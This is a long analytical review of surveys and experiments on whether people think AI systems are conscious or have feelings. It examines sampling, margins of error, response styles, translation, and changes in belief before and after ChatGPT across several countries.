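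Agnew also points out that leading AI models already do most of the things on the list. If so, many people have seen what they say would convince them and remain unconvinced. If the same participants answered both questions, at least 22% said both that spontaneous questions would be convincing and that no AI had ever seemed conscious to them, because 58.3% and 63.7% add up to 122%. Some of these people may have been thinking of an AI that starts conversations, which most chatbots do not do. Others may have picked "somewhat convincing" for evidence that would shift their opinion only a little. The most humanlike chatbot that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested asked follow-up questions but did not get significantly higher ratings for consciousness.

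Testing what influences people's judgments is more reliable than asking them what would influence them. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 South Koreans read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and then rated 99 AI-written passages from 1 to 5 for how conscious the AI seemed. Researchers can use such ratings to calculate which features of a passage, such as logical reasoning, go together with high scores, even if participants don't know their own criteria. But the method works only for features that can appear in a short text. Studying an AI that learns from someone over months would require a different kind of experiment.

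### Five countries, now and in the future

These Global Dialogues results all concern past impressions or imagined evidence. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* asked more directly about consciousness in current and future AI. It surveyed 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, an average of 494 per country. Participants also described AI and judged its agency and experience.

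People in the five countries differed in how far they considered AI conscious now, but their expectations for the future were more alike. The study's abstract contains no figures for individual countries, so it is unclear from the abstract which public was most willing to call AI conscious, how large the differences were, or whether a majority did so anywhere. The abstract also gives no date for "the future", which could matter a good deal, since the median probability in Dreksler and colleagues' American survey was twice as high for 2100 as for 2034.

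One explanation for the convergence is that people in all five countries expect the technology to end up in the same place but disagree about how far it has come. Another is that they have different machines in mind today, such as a chatbot they use every day or the AI in a phone's camera, but picture the same film robot when they think of the future. A third is that people who have no idea what will happen choose a number near the middle of the scale. This would pull every country's average towards the middle, so the countries would appear to agree even if their people were only equally unsure.

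The convergence counts against one simple explanation of the present differences, that people in one country choose higher numbers than people elsewhere whatever the question. If they did, their average should also be higher for future AI, unless answers about the future were so high everywhere that they reached the top of the scale. A habit of choosing the ends of the scale is harder to rule out. If most people doubt that AI is conscious now, those with this habit will answer close to zero and pull their country's average down. If opinion about future AI is evenly split, they will choose both ends in equal numbers, and their country's average will look like everyone else's. The averages could then converge even if the countries held identical views throughout. This habit would show up in the full distribution of each country's answers as a cluster at each end of the scale.

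Agency and experience both predicted whether people considered AI conscious. Experience was the stronger predictor for current AI, so people who thought AI could feel were the most likely to call it conscious. Colombatto and colleagues found the same for ChatGPT in the United States. Agency was the stronger predictor for future AI, perhaps because people who see AI as good at thinking and planning take this as a sign of rapid progress and expect consciousness to follow. The Global Dialogues answers about convincing behaviour loosely fit this pattern, since participants imagining a conscious AI gave more weight to learning and goals, which are closer to agency, than to empathy.

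As with Koban and Banks's robot, either judgement could have come first. People might decide that AI will become conscious and then credit today's systems with more ability to plan. Agency and experience also tend to be correlated, as they were in Gray and colleagues' study, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

People who attributed more mind to AI also described it in more emotional language. The researchers compared how emotional these descriptions were with how emotional participants assumed society's descriptions would be, and found only a weak correlation. The results of this comparison differed significantly between countries, especially for India and South Africa. The weak correlation is indirect evidence against Peters's worry that some people call AI conscious only because they think others expect it. If participants had mostly been repeating what they took to be the common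 view, their own descriptions should have matched it more closely. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the emotional tone of descriptions, not the answers about consciousness.

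## Who answers, and whether country scores can be compared

The studies that compare the most countries have few people in each. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 100 participants in each country except the United States, and the Global Dialogues spread about 1,000 people per round across dozens of countries. Small samples have a wide margin of error even when researchers draw them at random, and both studies used people who had signed up for online panels.

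### The margin of error in one country

If researchers draw *n* people at random from a country and a share *p* of them call a chatbot conscious, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 75 of 100 people say yes, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points, so the true share could easily be as low as 67% or as high as 83%.

A difference between two countries is less certain than either country's figure, because both samples contribute error. If each country has 100 respondents and a result near 75%, each figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, and the difference has a margin of 8.5 × √2, or about 12 points. Chance could therefore explain a gap between 75% in one country and 65% in the other. Reducing the margin for a single country's figure to 3 points would take about 800 respondents.

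| Sample | Result | People | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-country study, everyone | 75% | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| Ten-country study, one country with the same result | 75% | 100 | 8.5 |
| Global Dialogues, everyone | 36% | 1,023 | 2.9 |
| Global Dialogues, average country if there were 70 | 36% | 15 | 24 |

With a margin of error of 24 points, a national figure of 36% is compatible with a true value anywhere from 12% to 60%. The formula is rough for samples this small, but a more exact one gives a range nearly as wide. Fifteen participants is also only the average, so a small country may have had just a handful.

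Real margins of error are usually somewhat larger than the formula gives. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. The formula gives a margin of at most 1.4 points for that sample size, but Pew reports 1.6 because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others'. A margin of error also covers only the random variation that comes from drawing a sample. It assumes everyone in the country had a known chance of selection, which is not true of people who never joined the panel.

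### Ten countries as ten data points

The ten-country study found a correlation of 0.52 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how humanlike people there found the chatbot. Each country supplies one data point, so the sample size is ten, and recruiting more people per country would have done little to make the estimate more precise.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the error around a high one is lopsided. The usual remedy is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has roughly symmetrical errors. For *r* = 0.52, *z* is 0.576, and with ten countries its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3) = 1/√7, or 0.378. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for *z* from −0.165 to 1.317, which converts back to correlations from −0.16 to 0.87. The data are therefore compatible with a very strong relationship, no relationship, or a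 weak one in the opposite direction. The published *p*-value of 0.127 means that if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 13% of the time.

A study would need at least 15 countries to distinguish a correlation of 0.52 from zero, and about 27 to have a good (80%) chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 across 25 countries between national income per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation is 0.61 to 0.91.

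The gap of 0.69 points between the two groups of countries is too large to be an accident, but it is less certain than an ordinary calculation suggests. That calculation makes the gap look far more secure than the correlation, with a margin of 0.15 points and a distance from zero of more than nine standard errors. But it assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the results. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who call their groups "emergent", chose the division with the widest gap from the 210 ways to divide ten countries into a group of six and a group of four. Sorting alone would produce a gap of 0.18 points, so the observed gap should be compared with that figure rather than with zero.

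The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. A prediction that the four richest countries would give the four lowest averages would have had a 1 in 210 chance of coming true by luck, but nobody is known to have made that prediction. Countries differ in so many ways that researchers can usually find some trait that matches the grouping after seeing the results. A better test would be to write down a prediction for new countries before collecting the data, for instance that Kenya and Turkey will score higher than Canada and France.

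### People whom online panels miss

Participants in the ten-country study needed internet access, panel membership and enough comfort with typing to chat for four minutes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the samples nationally representative, but people without internet access could not take part.

How much this matters depends on how many people the panel misses. Suppose that 75% of panel members call a chatbot conscious in each of two countries, and that the panel represents 95% of adults in the richer country and 60% in the poorer one. Depending on how many of the missing people agree, the national figure could be anywhere from 71% to 76% in the richer country and from 45% to 85% in the poorer one. Recruiting more panel members would not narrow either range. For a survey commissioned by Google in autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, about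 1,000 in each. The margin of error is about 3 points per country, but the survey still can't represent Indians who are not online.

Pew's 2025 survey, which covered every country in the ten-country study except Egypt, gives an idea of who might be missing. In 23 of its 25 countries, interviewers telephoned people or visited them in person, so respondents did not need to be online.

| Country | Heard nothing at all about AI | More concerned than excited about AI | Did not say how AI makes them feel |
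|---|---|---|---|
| *Found the chatbot more humanlike* | | | |
| Indonesia | 43% | 32% | 5% |
| India | 35% | 19% | 26% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Brazil | 30% | 48% | 5% |
| Mexico | 27% | 35% | 6% |
| *Found the chatbot less humanlike* | | | |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 1% |
| Japan | 11% | 28% | 1% |
| United States | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Germany | 4% | 29% | 1% |

In each of the five countries that found the chatbot more humanlike, a larger share of people had heard nothing about AI than in any of the other four. Few of those people are likely to belong to an online panel. The German sample may therefore have resembled German adults fairly well, and the Indian sample may have resembled Indian adults less closely, because only 46% of people in India had heard even a little about AI. The Indian sample was also limited to people who could answer in Hindi, which many Indians do not speak.

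Even among people who are online, panels may attract the heaviest users. In Poland, 68% of those who use the internet almost constantly had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of those who use it less. The national figure was 34%, so about a fifth of Poles are near-constant users. If half of a panel's members were near-constant users, 47% of the panel would have heard a lot about AI, 13 points above the national figure. Quotas for age and sex would remove only part of this error. Pew also weights its American panel by how often people use the internet. Panels in other countries could be weighted the same way if someone had measured internet use there with a random sample.

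Pew also found that near-constant internet users were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Online panels may therefore overstate a country's excitement about AI. It is less clear whether they also overstate how far people attribute a mind to AI, since someone can be excited about a useful tool without thinking it feels anything.

Removing careless participants is another form of selection. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues excluded 30% of participants in their first study (481 of 1,581) and 34% in their second (1,212 of 3,612). Pew removed three people from its June survey of more than 5,000 Americans. But Pew used much looser rules, looking for people who skipped very many questions or always picked the first or last answer, so we can't tell from these rates how much more careless the opt-in panels were. Excluding inattentive people is sensible, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues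 give only total exclusions, not figures for each country. If the checks removed half of the participants in one country and a tenth in another, the remaining samples would differ in patience and reading skill as well as in nationality.

People also refuse at every stage of Pew's American surveys, so only about 3% of those originally selected answer. Pew can at least compare its respondents with official figures for the population they came from.

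### Companion-chatbot users and everyone else

If a panel contains too many chatbot users, the effect on the survey's results depends on how differently users answer. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) found one of the sharpest contrasts. In January and February 2023, it surveyed 82 regular users of the companion chatbot Replika and 135 people in the United States and Britain who did not use it. Each rating below is an average of several questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

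| What participants rated | Replika users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 |
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Experience | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 |

Users gave higher ratings for experience, consciousness and human likeness. Their ratings for agency were slightly lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that users simply praised their chatbot on every question. They differed mainly in being readier to think it could feel. Even so, their average rating for consciousness was exactly at the midpoint of the scale, and their average for experience was below it.

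Using Replika may not have caused any of this. Guingrich and Graziano recruited the users from a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts with about 60,000 members. People who tried the app and felt they were talking to nobody had probably left. About 70% of the users were men, compared with 42% of the non-users. The tasks also differed, because users described a chatbot they knew, while non-users read a paragraph about Replika, saw pictures of it and imagined using it. Guingrich and Graziano say their design can show only correlations, and they planned a study that would randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot every day.

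Pollsters have the same problem with much larger samples. Gallup's 2026 survey for Microsoft found that frequent users of AI trust it more and worry about it less. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told the news site 404 Media that the company does not know whether experience makes people more comfortable with AI or whether people who are comfortable with it use it more (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

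The Replika figures allow a rough estimate of how far a country's average would be off if its panel included too many companion-chatbot users. The error equals the excess share of users multiplied by the difference between users' and non-users' average scores, which is 0.99 for consciousness. If a panel contained 10 percentage points more users than the population, its average for consciousness would be too high by 0.1 × 0.99, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

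The same method shows that companion-chatbot users can't account for the gap between the two groups of countries in the ten-country study. Users and non-users differed by 1.34 points on human likeness, or about 0.89 points on a scale from 1 to 5. To produce a gap of 0.69 points, the share of users would have to be 77 percentage points higher in one group of countries than in the other. Ordinary chatbot use is no better an explanation, because previous use of AI made no significant difference to the ratings in that study. If the panels distorted the comparison, it was probably through other traits of their members.

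Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recorded several factors that might explain the gap between countries, including education, religion, strength of religious feeling and resistance to digital technology. They published their data, so anyone could check whether the gap shrinks when people with similar education and religious commitment are compared across countries. That comparison would still leave out people who are not online.

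### What the large international surveys ask

Pew and Gallup could ask about AI minds in samples that include people outside online panels, but their major surveys of attitudes to AI have so far covered other topics.

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they had heard about AI, whether its growing use made them more excited or more concerned, and how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate it. None of these questions concerns feelings or consciousness in AI, though the same interviews included other questions that Pew publishes separately. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers a later Pew survey of 37 countries, with chapters on jobs, awareness, young people's views, concern and trust in regulators. In a survey titled "Global AI", Pew asked Americans whether AI will widen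 the gap between rich and poor countries (wording in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire*, 2026).

Gallup's survey for Microsoft also covered 37 countries, and the company intends to reach 140. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern, with high levels of worry in Western countries. According to Gault, the survey measures awareness of AI, frequency of use, emotional response, expected impact and trust. "Emotional response" means the respondent's own emotions about AI, not any emotions that AI might have.

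General attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for the missing question. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 32% were mainly concerned about AI in the five countries where people in the ten-country study found the chatbot more humanlike, and 31% in the four where they found it less so. Of the nine countries, the United States was the most worried and South Korea the least, although people in both found the chatbot less humanlike. Gallup found that negative emotions towards AI outweighed positive ones in only three places, Egypt, Palestine and the United States. Egyptians had found the chatbot more humanlike, while Americans had found it less so.

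As a result, most of the evidence on how people view AI minds comes from the surveys with weaker samples. Adding one question to an existing survey with a better sample would help a great deal. The question could be "Do you think that chatbots such as ChatGPT have feelings?", with yes, no and not sure as answers. With about 1,000 people per country, the margin of error would be around 3 percentage points before adjusting for weighting.

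### Habits of answering

Even with good samples, country scores would not be comparable if response styles differed between countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues counted a higher number as more humanlike on all ten items in the ten-country study, so a participant who tended to choose high numbers would appear to see a mind in the chatbot.

Pew asked respondents how much they trusted three rival powers to regulate AI effectively, which gives indirect evidence about such habits. The table shows the share with some or a lot of trust in each power.

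| Country | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| India | 64% | 27% | 44% |
| Brazil | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | 35% |
| South Korea | 58% | 21% | 53% |
| Germany | 33% | 23% | 71% |
| United States | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Japan | 41% | 7% | 43% |

Nigerians gave favourable answers about all three, while Germans and Japanese distinguished much more sharply between them. Nigerians may really trust all three, or many may tend to give interviewers positive answers. If that tendency also shaped their answers about a chatbot, their ratings would be high whatever they thought of it.

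But Brazilians and Mexicans expressed little trust in any of the three, and they also found the chatbot more humanlike. A general habit of answering favourably, shared by all the countries in that group, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because trusting a government is very different from rating a chatbot. Pew's respondents also spoke to an interviewer, while the chatbot's users filled in a form.

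Countries also differ in how many people don't answer a question, which can change a comparison considerably. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI made people feel, 16% of Indians and 10% of Americans were mainly excited, a gap of 6 points. But 26% of Indians gave no answer, compared with 1% of Americans. Among those who answered, about 22% of Indians and 10% of Americans were mainly excited, so leaving out people who didn't answer nearly doubles the gap. An online form that requires an answer pushes people who would otherwise skip the question to choose something, perhaps the midpoint or the more favorable end of the scale.

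The interview method may explain some of these missing answers. The median share of people who did not answer was 2% in the 13 countries where Pew interviewed by telephone and 10% in the ten where interviewers visited people. Most of those ten countries are poorer, but Israel is not, and 16% did not answer there. Pew still mixes methods, and its spring 2026 survey combined telephone, face-to-face and online interviews (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). A researcher who added a question about AI minds would have to check whether people are more embarrassed to say that a chatbot has feelings when an interviewer is present than when they answer online.

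### Rating a human, a dog and a rock as well

Researchers can look for a response style by having people rate things other than the chatbot. The average scores below are invented and show how conscious people rate each thing on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What people rate | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Chatbot | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
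| Human | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| **Chatbot minus rock** | **1.3** | **1.3** | **1.8** |

The chatbot scores 3.0 in both B and C, half a point more than in A, but the other ratings suggest that people in B and C are not equally inclined to see a mind in it. People in B also give the rock and the dog half a point more, and they would presumably do the same for the human if the scale did not end at 5. They seem to hold the same views as people in A but choose higher numbers. In C only the chatbot's score is higher, so a general habit of choosing higher numbers can't explain the difference. B and C would look the same in a survey that asked only about the chatbot.

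The Italian and English versions of the awareness scale included these comparisons, with a robot instead of the chatbot. Subtracting the rock's score reduces the difference between the Italian and English robot scores from 0.15 to 0.11, so a general habit of choosing higher numbers would explain little of the difference.

This method can't detect an answering habit that applies only to the chatbot, such as politeness towards something that has just made pleasant conversation. It may also remove a real difference between countries. In a country where many people believe that rocks and rivers have spirits, a high score for the rock is a sincere opinion, and subtracting it from the chatbot's score would treat that opinion as an answering habit.

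The human, the dog and the rock would also fail to reveal most translation problems. Suppose one questionnaire asks whether something "has consciousness" and another whether it "is aware", as the published German and Arabic labels of the Godspeed questionnaire do. People will say yes to both for a human and a dog, and no to both for a rock. Only the chatbot is something many people would call aware but not conscious, so its score would change with the wording while the other three stayed the same, as in country C. Adding a pocket calculator or a thermostat would help, because a high score for either would show that people were applying the word loosely to machines.

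A simpler-looking remedy is to rescale the answers within each country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this with the length of participants' messages, since the same remark takes more words in some languages than in others. They subtracted the country's lowest value from each person's value and divided by the country's range, so that every country's values ran from 0 to 1. This works for comparing people within a country but is useless for comparing countries, because it can remove real differences in opinion along with differences in answering habits.

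### Translation and the chatbot's fluency

The ten-country study used nine languages, but participants in Nigeria and the United States both answered in English, and the chatbot replied to both in English. Nigerians found the chatbot more humanlike than Americans did. Translation can't explain that difference, although some English words may mean slightly different things in the two countries. Translation could still explain differences between countries that used different languages. To measure its effect, researchers could recruit bilingual people in one country and randomly assign each person to one language. Pew already interviews Americans in both English and Spanish, so such a trial would be practical in the United States.

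Chatbot studies have a further complication that surveys about a pictured robot do not. A language model may write one language better than another, so people in different countries are in effect talking to different machines. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues always gave GPT-4o its instructions in English and had it converse in the participant's language. When discussing Gemini, which they used to label the open answers, they acknowledge that the performance of language models varies between languages. The same could be true of GPT-4o, the chatbot that participants rated, even though users from every country tried it out beforehand.

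Models have far less Hindi and Indonesian text to learn from than German or Japanese text, so their Hindi and Indonesian may be clumsier. If clumsy language makes a chatbot seem less human, it probably lowered the ratings from the Indian and Indonesian samples. Those ratings were still the higher ones, so the published gap might have been wider if the chatbots had written equally well in every language.

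Clumsiness could also have the opposite effect, because some participants regarded typing errors as a human trait and might see an odd phrase the same way. Timing matters too, since more than a fifth of participants mentioned reply speed. A slow connection, or a language that takes the model longer to write, would add pauses that someone might read as thought or as a fault. Participants also chose what to talk about, so the conversations differed from country to country.

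The researchers published the conversations, so some of this can be tested. Native speakers could grade the chatbot's language in each country without seeing the participants' ratings. Fluency would be an unlikely source of the gap if the grades did not differ between countries, or if better language did not go with higher ratings within a country. Alternatively, researchers could show everyone the same transcript, carefully translated, at the same speed. Participants would not talk to the chatbot themselves, but Hindi and German speakers would be judging nearly the same behaviour.

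## What changed after ChatGPT

The large international studies cannot show whether beliefs about AI minds changed after November 2022, because they have no earlier figures for comparison. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed their ten countries in 2024, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked its consciousness question in 2025. To measure a change, researchers need to ask the same question before and after ChatGPT's release, using the same kind of sample and the same method. Otherwise a new wording or a new panel can look like a change of opinion. AIMS comes close to meeting these requirements, but only for the United States.

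### AIMS from 2021 to 2024

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, started its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the first wave, 1,232 US adults answered online in November and December 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). The polling company Ipsos recruited them using census-based quotas. The researchers then weighted the answers by raking, which means adjusting the weights for one trait after another until the sample matches the census on all of them. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, so the 1,232 answers were about as informative as 942 equally weighted ones.

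Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis surveyed 1,169 adults for the second wave in April and May 2023, using almost the same questionnaire (*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 2023). A supplementary wave that year surveyed 1,099 people and added some questions, including one about ChatGPT. The third main wave, in November and December 2024, also had 1,099 people (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). The researchers recruited through several commercial panels, so the mix may have varied between waves.

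Respondents rated a long series of statements, many about how people should treat sentient AIs, before answering the questions about whether sentient AI exists. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that this probably implied that such AIs were possible. This could have raised the percentages, but an equal increase in every wave would not create a false trend.

*Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports that 18% of respondents in 2021 said some existing robots or AIs were sentient. The figure was 20% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Chance could easily explain the 2-point rise from 2021 to 2023, which has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The 3-point fall from 2023 to 2024 is also just within its margin of error, and the 2024 figure is unweighted. The belief that some existing AI was sentient was about as common before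 the LaMDA story as it was two years after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, 45% said that no existing AI was sentient and 38% were not sure.

The 10% who thought in 2023 that ChatGPT was sentient can't be compared with a figure from 2021, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

Opinions on whether AI could ever be sentient were just as stable.

| Could robots or AIs ever be sentient? | 2021 (weighted) | 2024 (unweighted) |
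|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 35% |
| No | 24% | 25% |
| Not sure | 42% | 40% |

When each survey questions different people, opposite changes in opinion can cancel out in the results. Some people may have started to believe in AI sentience after a fluent conversation with a chatbot, while others may have stopped believing in it after seeing one make silly mistakes. Researchers would have to question the same people twice to detect this.

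### What did change

Pauketat and colleagues compared 2021 and 2023 results for 93 survey items and combined scores, and found statistically significant changes in nine. Chance alone would normally produce four or five at the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives low, so most of the nine changes are probably real.

One change was a rise in mind perception, measured as the average of four ratings of current AIs from 0 to 100. Two ratings concern experience (having feelings and experiencing emotions) and two concern agency (thinking analytically and being rational). The researchers specifically report that the rating for thinking analytically rose. Someone who had watched ChatGPT write an essay could reasonably have raised that rating without becoming more inclined to think that a machine feels. The average doesn't show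 which kind of rating changed, because an AI rated 20 on both experience items and 70 on both agency items gets the same 45 as one rated 45 on all four.

Respondents also became more confident that AI would be sentient within 100 years. In 2021, they had put the chance at 60% on average, which is surprisingly high given that 24% thought AI sentience was impossible. If that 24% all answered 0%, the other respondents must have averaged 79%, even though more than half of them were unsure whether AI sentience was possible. People who choose "not sure" when they can may still give quite a high number when they have to answer on a slider.

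Pauketat and colleagues report that the median forecast for the arrival of sentient AI fell from 10 years away in 2021 to 5 in 2023, but the change was not statistically significant. They also describe the drop as three years, which doesn't match those medians. Both medians exclude respondents who answered "never", so they don't show when the typical American expects sentient AI.

A change in the instructions could have shortened the forecasts too. In 2021, respondents had to enter 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023, 0 meant "already" and −1 meant "never". If someone skimmed the instructions and typed 0 to mean "zero years from now", their answer would have been excluded from the 2021 median as a "never" but counted as a forecast of zero years in 2023.

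Suppose that 10 out of 100 people did this in both years, while 44 answered 5 years and 46 answered 10. Under the 2021 instructions, the ten zeros would be excluded and the median would be 10 years. Under the 2023 instructions, they would be included and the median would be 5, although nobody had changed their mind. These numbers are invented, and there may have been far fewer careless answers, but people tend to give round numbers in forecasts, so a small shift can change the median a lot.

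### Other events between the waves

Even the changes that are probably real can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. The LaMDA story broke between the first two waves, about five months before ChatGPT's release. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) cites coverage of the story as an example of public discussion turning to AI sentience. In March 2023, just before the second wave, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and well-known researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A wave in October 2022 would have separated the effect of the LaMDA story from the effects of later events, but AIMS collected no data that autumn.

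News and fiction may have mattered more than contact with the technology. Respondents in 2023 reported significantly more exposure to stories and information about AI than those in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues found that in the 2021 wave, people with more of this exposure gave different answers on seven of nine forecasts, while owning an AI or robotic device made no significant difference to any. This is a correlation, so it may arise because people who already find machine minds plausible seek out more science fiction.

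Many Americans had little direct experience with AI even in late 2024. Only 29% of the main AIMS sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the listed experiences, which included talking about AI with friends or family. The 29% figure probably understates use, since some people may not consider typing a request to ChatGPT a conversation.

### A different panel in the same months

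In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 US adults on Prolific, using the platform's representative-sample option. Both groups answered the same questions at the same time, so the differences between them show how much the choice of panel affects the results.

| Unweighted answers, late 2024 | Main AIMS sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
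| Existing AI is sentient: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Existing AI is sentient: no | 45% | 64% |
| Existing AI is sentient: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| AI could ever be sentient: yes | 35% | 41% |

The 6-point gap in belief in existing sentient AI is larger than any change between the AIMS waves. If the researchers had switched to Prolific after 2021, they would have seen that belief fall from 18% to 11%, and might have concluded that experience with chatbots had made Americans more sceptical. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, whereas about 10% of the comparisons between 2021 and 2023 showed a significant difference.

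The main sample averaged 45.6 for mind perception and the Prolific sample 40.6, and differences in who was in each sample do not explain the gap. Given traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI, the Prolific participants should have scored about 2 points higher than the main sample. They scored 5 points lower, so about 7 points remain unexplained. Colombatto and colleagues recruited through Prolific, as did Dreksler and colleagues, so a difference between their results and those of an earlier survey from another panel would be weak evidence of change over time.

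### An early snapshot

Before ChatGPT's release, Scott, Niess and colleagues asked people directly about consciousness for *Do You Mind?* (2023). They collected the answers over three days but don't say which, so it is unclear whether people answered before or after the LaMDA story. The 100 participants, mostly from the United States and Europe, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The researchers rejected another 33 responses, largely because they seemed automated.

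Each participant watched a short video of a robot vacuum cleaner, the voice assistant Alexa or OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3, then rated its consciousness from 0 to 10. Scott and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or higher as attributing some consciousness. They treated 1 as a denial because participants had to move the slider to record an answer.

| Technology | Participants | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 6 or higher |
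|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| GPT-3 | 29 | 21 | 11 |
| Alexa | 30 | 19 | 13 |
| **All** | **100** | **63** | **40** |

The counts in the table come from the individual ratings that the researchers published. Their text gives 22 for the vacuum cleaner and 17 for Alexa, but those figures don't add up to their own total of 63.

A majority of participants, 63% in total, attributed some consciousness to a machine before ChatGPT existed. That is close to the Waterloo survey's 67% from 2023, but the similarity is not evidence of stable opinion because the scales, cut-offs, samples and machines all differed. For GPT-3 alone, the figure was 72% (21 of 29 people), with a margin of error of about 16 points even if one treats the participants as a random sample.

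About 39% of the people who saw the vacuum cleaner chose a number above the midpoint, as did 38% of those who saw GPT-3. Either many participants thought a vacuum cleaner was quite conscious, or they used the word loosely, perhaps for anything that reacts to its surroundings. When the researchers asked what "conscious" meant, 56 participants mentioned awareness of something. Careless answers from people hurrying through paid tasks could also have raised the ratings for all three machines.

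### Does using a chatbot change people's beliefs?

Survey results are mixed on whether people who use AI more attribute more mind to it. Ratings were higher among frequent ChatGPT users in the Waterloo survey and among Replika users, but previous AI use made no significant difference to the humanlikeness ratings in the ten-country study. Scott and colleagues also found no significant effect of familiarity with the technology, though with 100 participants they could have missed a moderate one.

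Of the two AIMS samples from 2024, the Prolific sample had more experience with AI and attributed less mind to it. Among individual respondents, however, those with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more mind to it. Comparing groups can therefore mislead about how exposure affects a person, and neither comparison shows whether the exposure or the attribution of mind came first.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. They made the versions by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship with the user, then adding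 or subtracting it in different amounts. The warmest version joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have life experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people talked to one of the versions once and answered the final questions a month later.

After four weeks, belief in AI consciousness was 4.93 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, but a single session had no significant effect. Kirk and colleagues generally report effects as the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI, so people who talked to the relationship-seeking version most likely ended up believing in AI consciousness slightly more than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding one.

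That is good evidence that a chatbot's character can influence belief, but it doesn't settle whether using one does. The researchers asked about consciousness only once, at the end, so the warm versions could have raised belief, the cold ones could have lowered it, or both. Belief could even have fallen in every group, but by less among those with a warm AI. The experiment also didn't include people who used no AI, and a third of the four-week participants had already turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. To measure the effect of use, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else, and ask both groups about consciousness before and after.

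One session had no significant effect, which fits the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, where a more humanlike manner didn't significantly raise consciousness ratings after a few minutes' chat. Belief may change only with repeated sessions. But an effect significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the two effects differ, especially when the second group is smaller. The single-session participants also answered a month later, so a brief effect could have faded.

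Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had told their chatbot not to claim human characteristics, whereas the warm versions of Llama simulated feelings and described experiences they could not have had. Hearing such claims every weekday for a month may have shifted people's beliefs even if a friendly tone alone would not have. The Llama experiment changed all of these features together, so it can't separate their effects.

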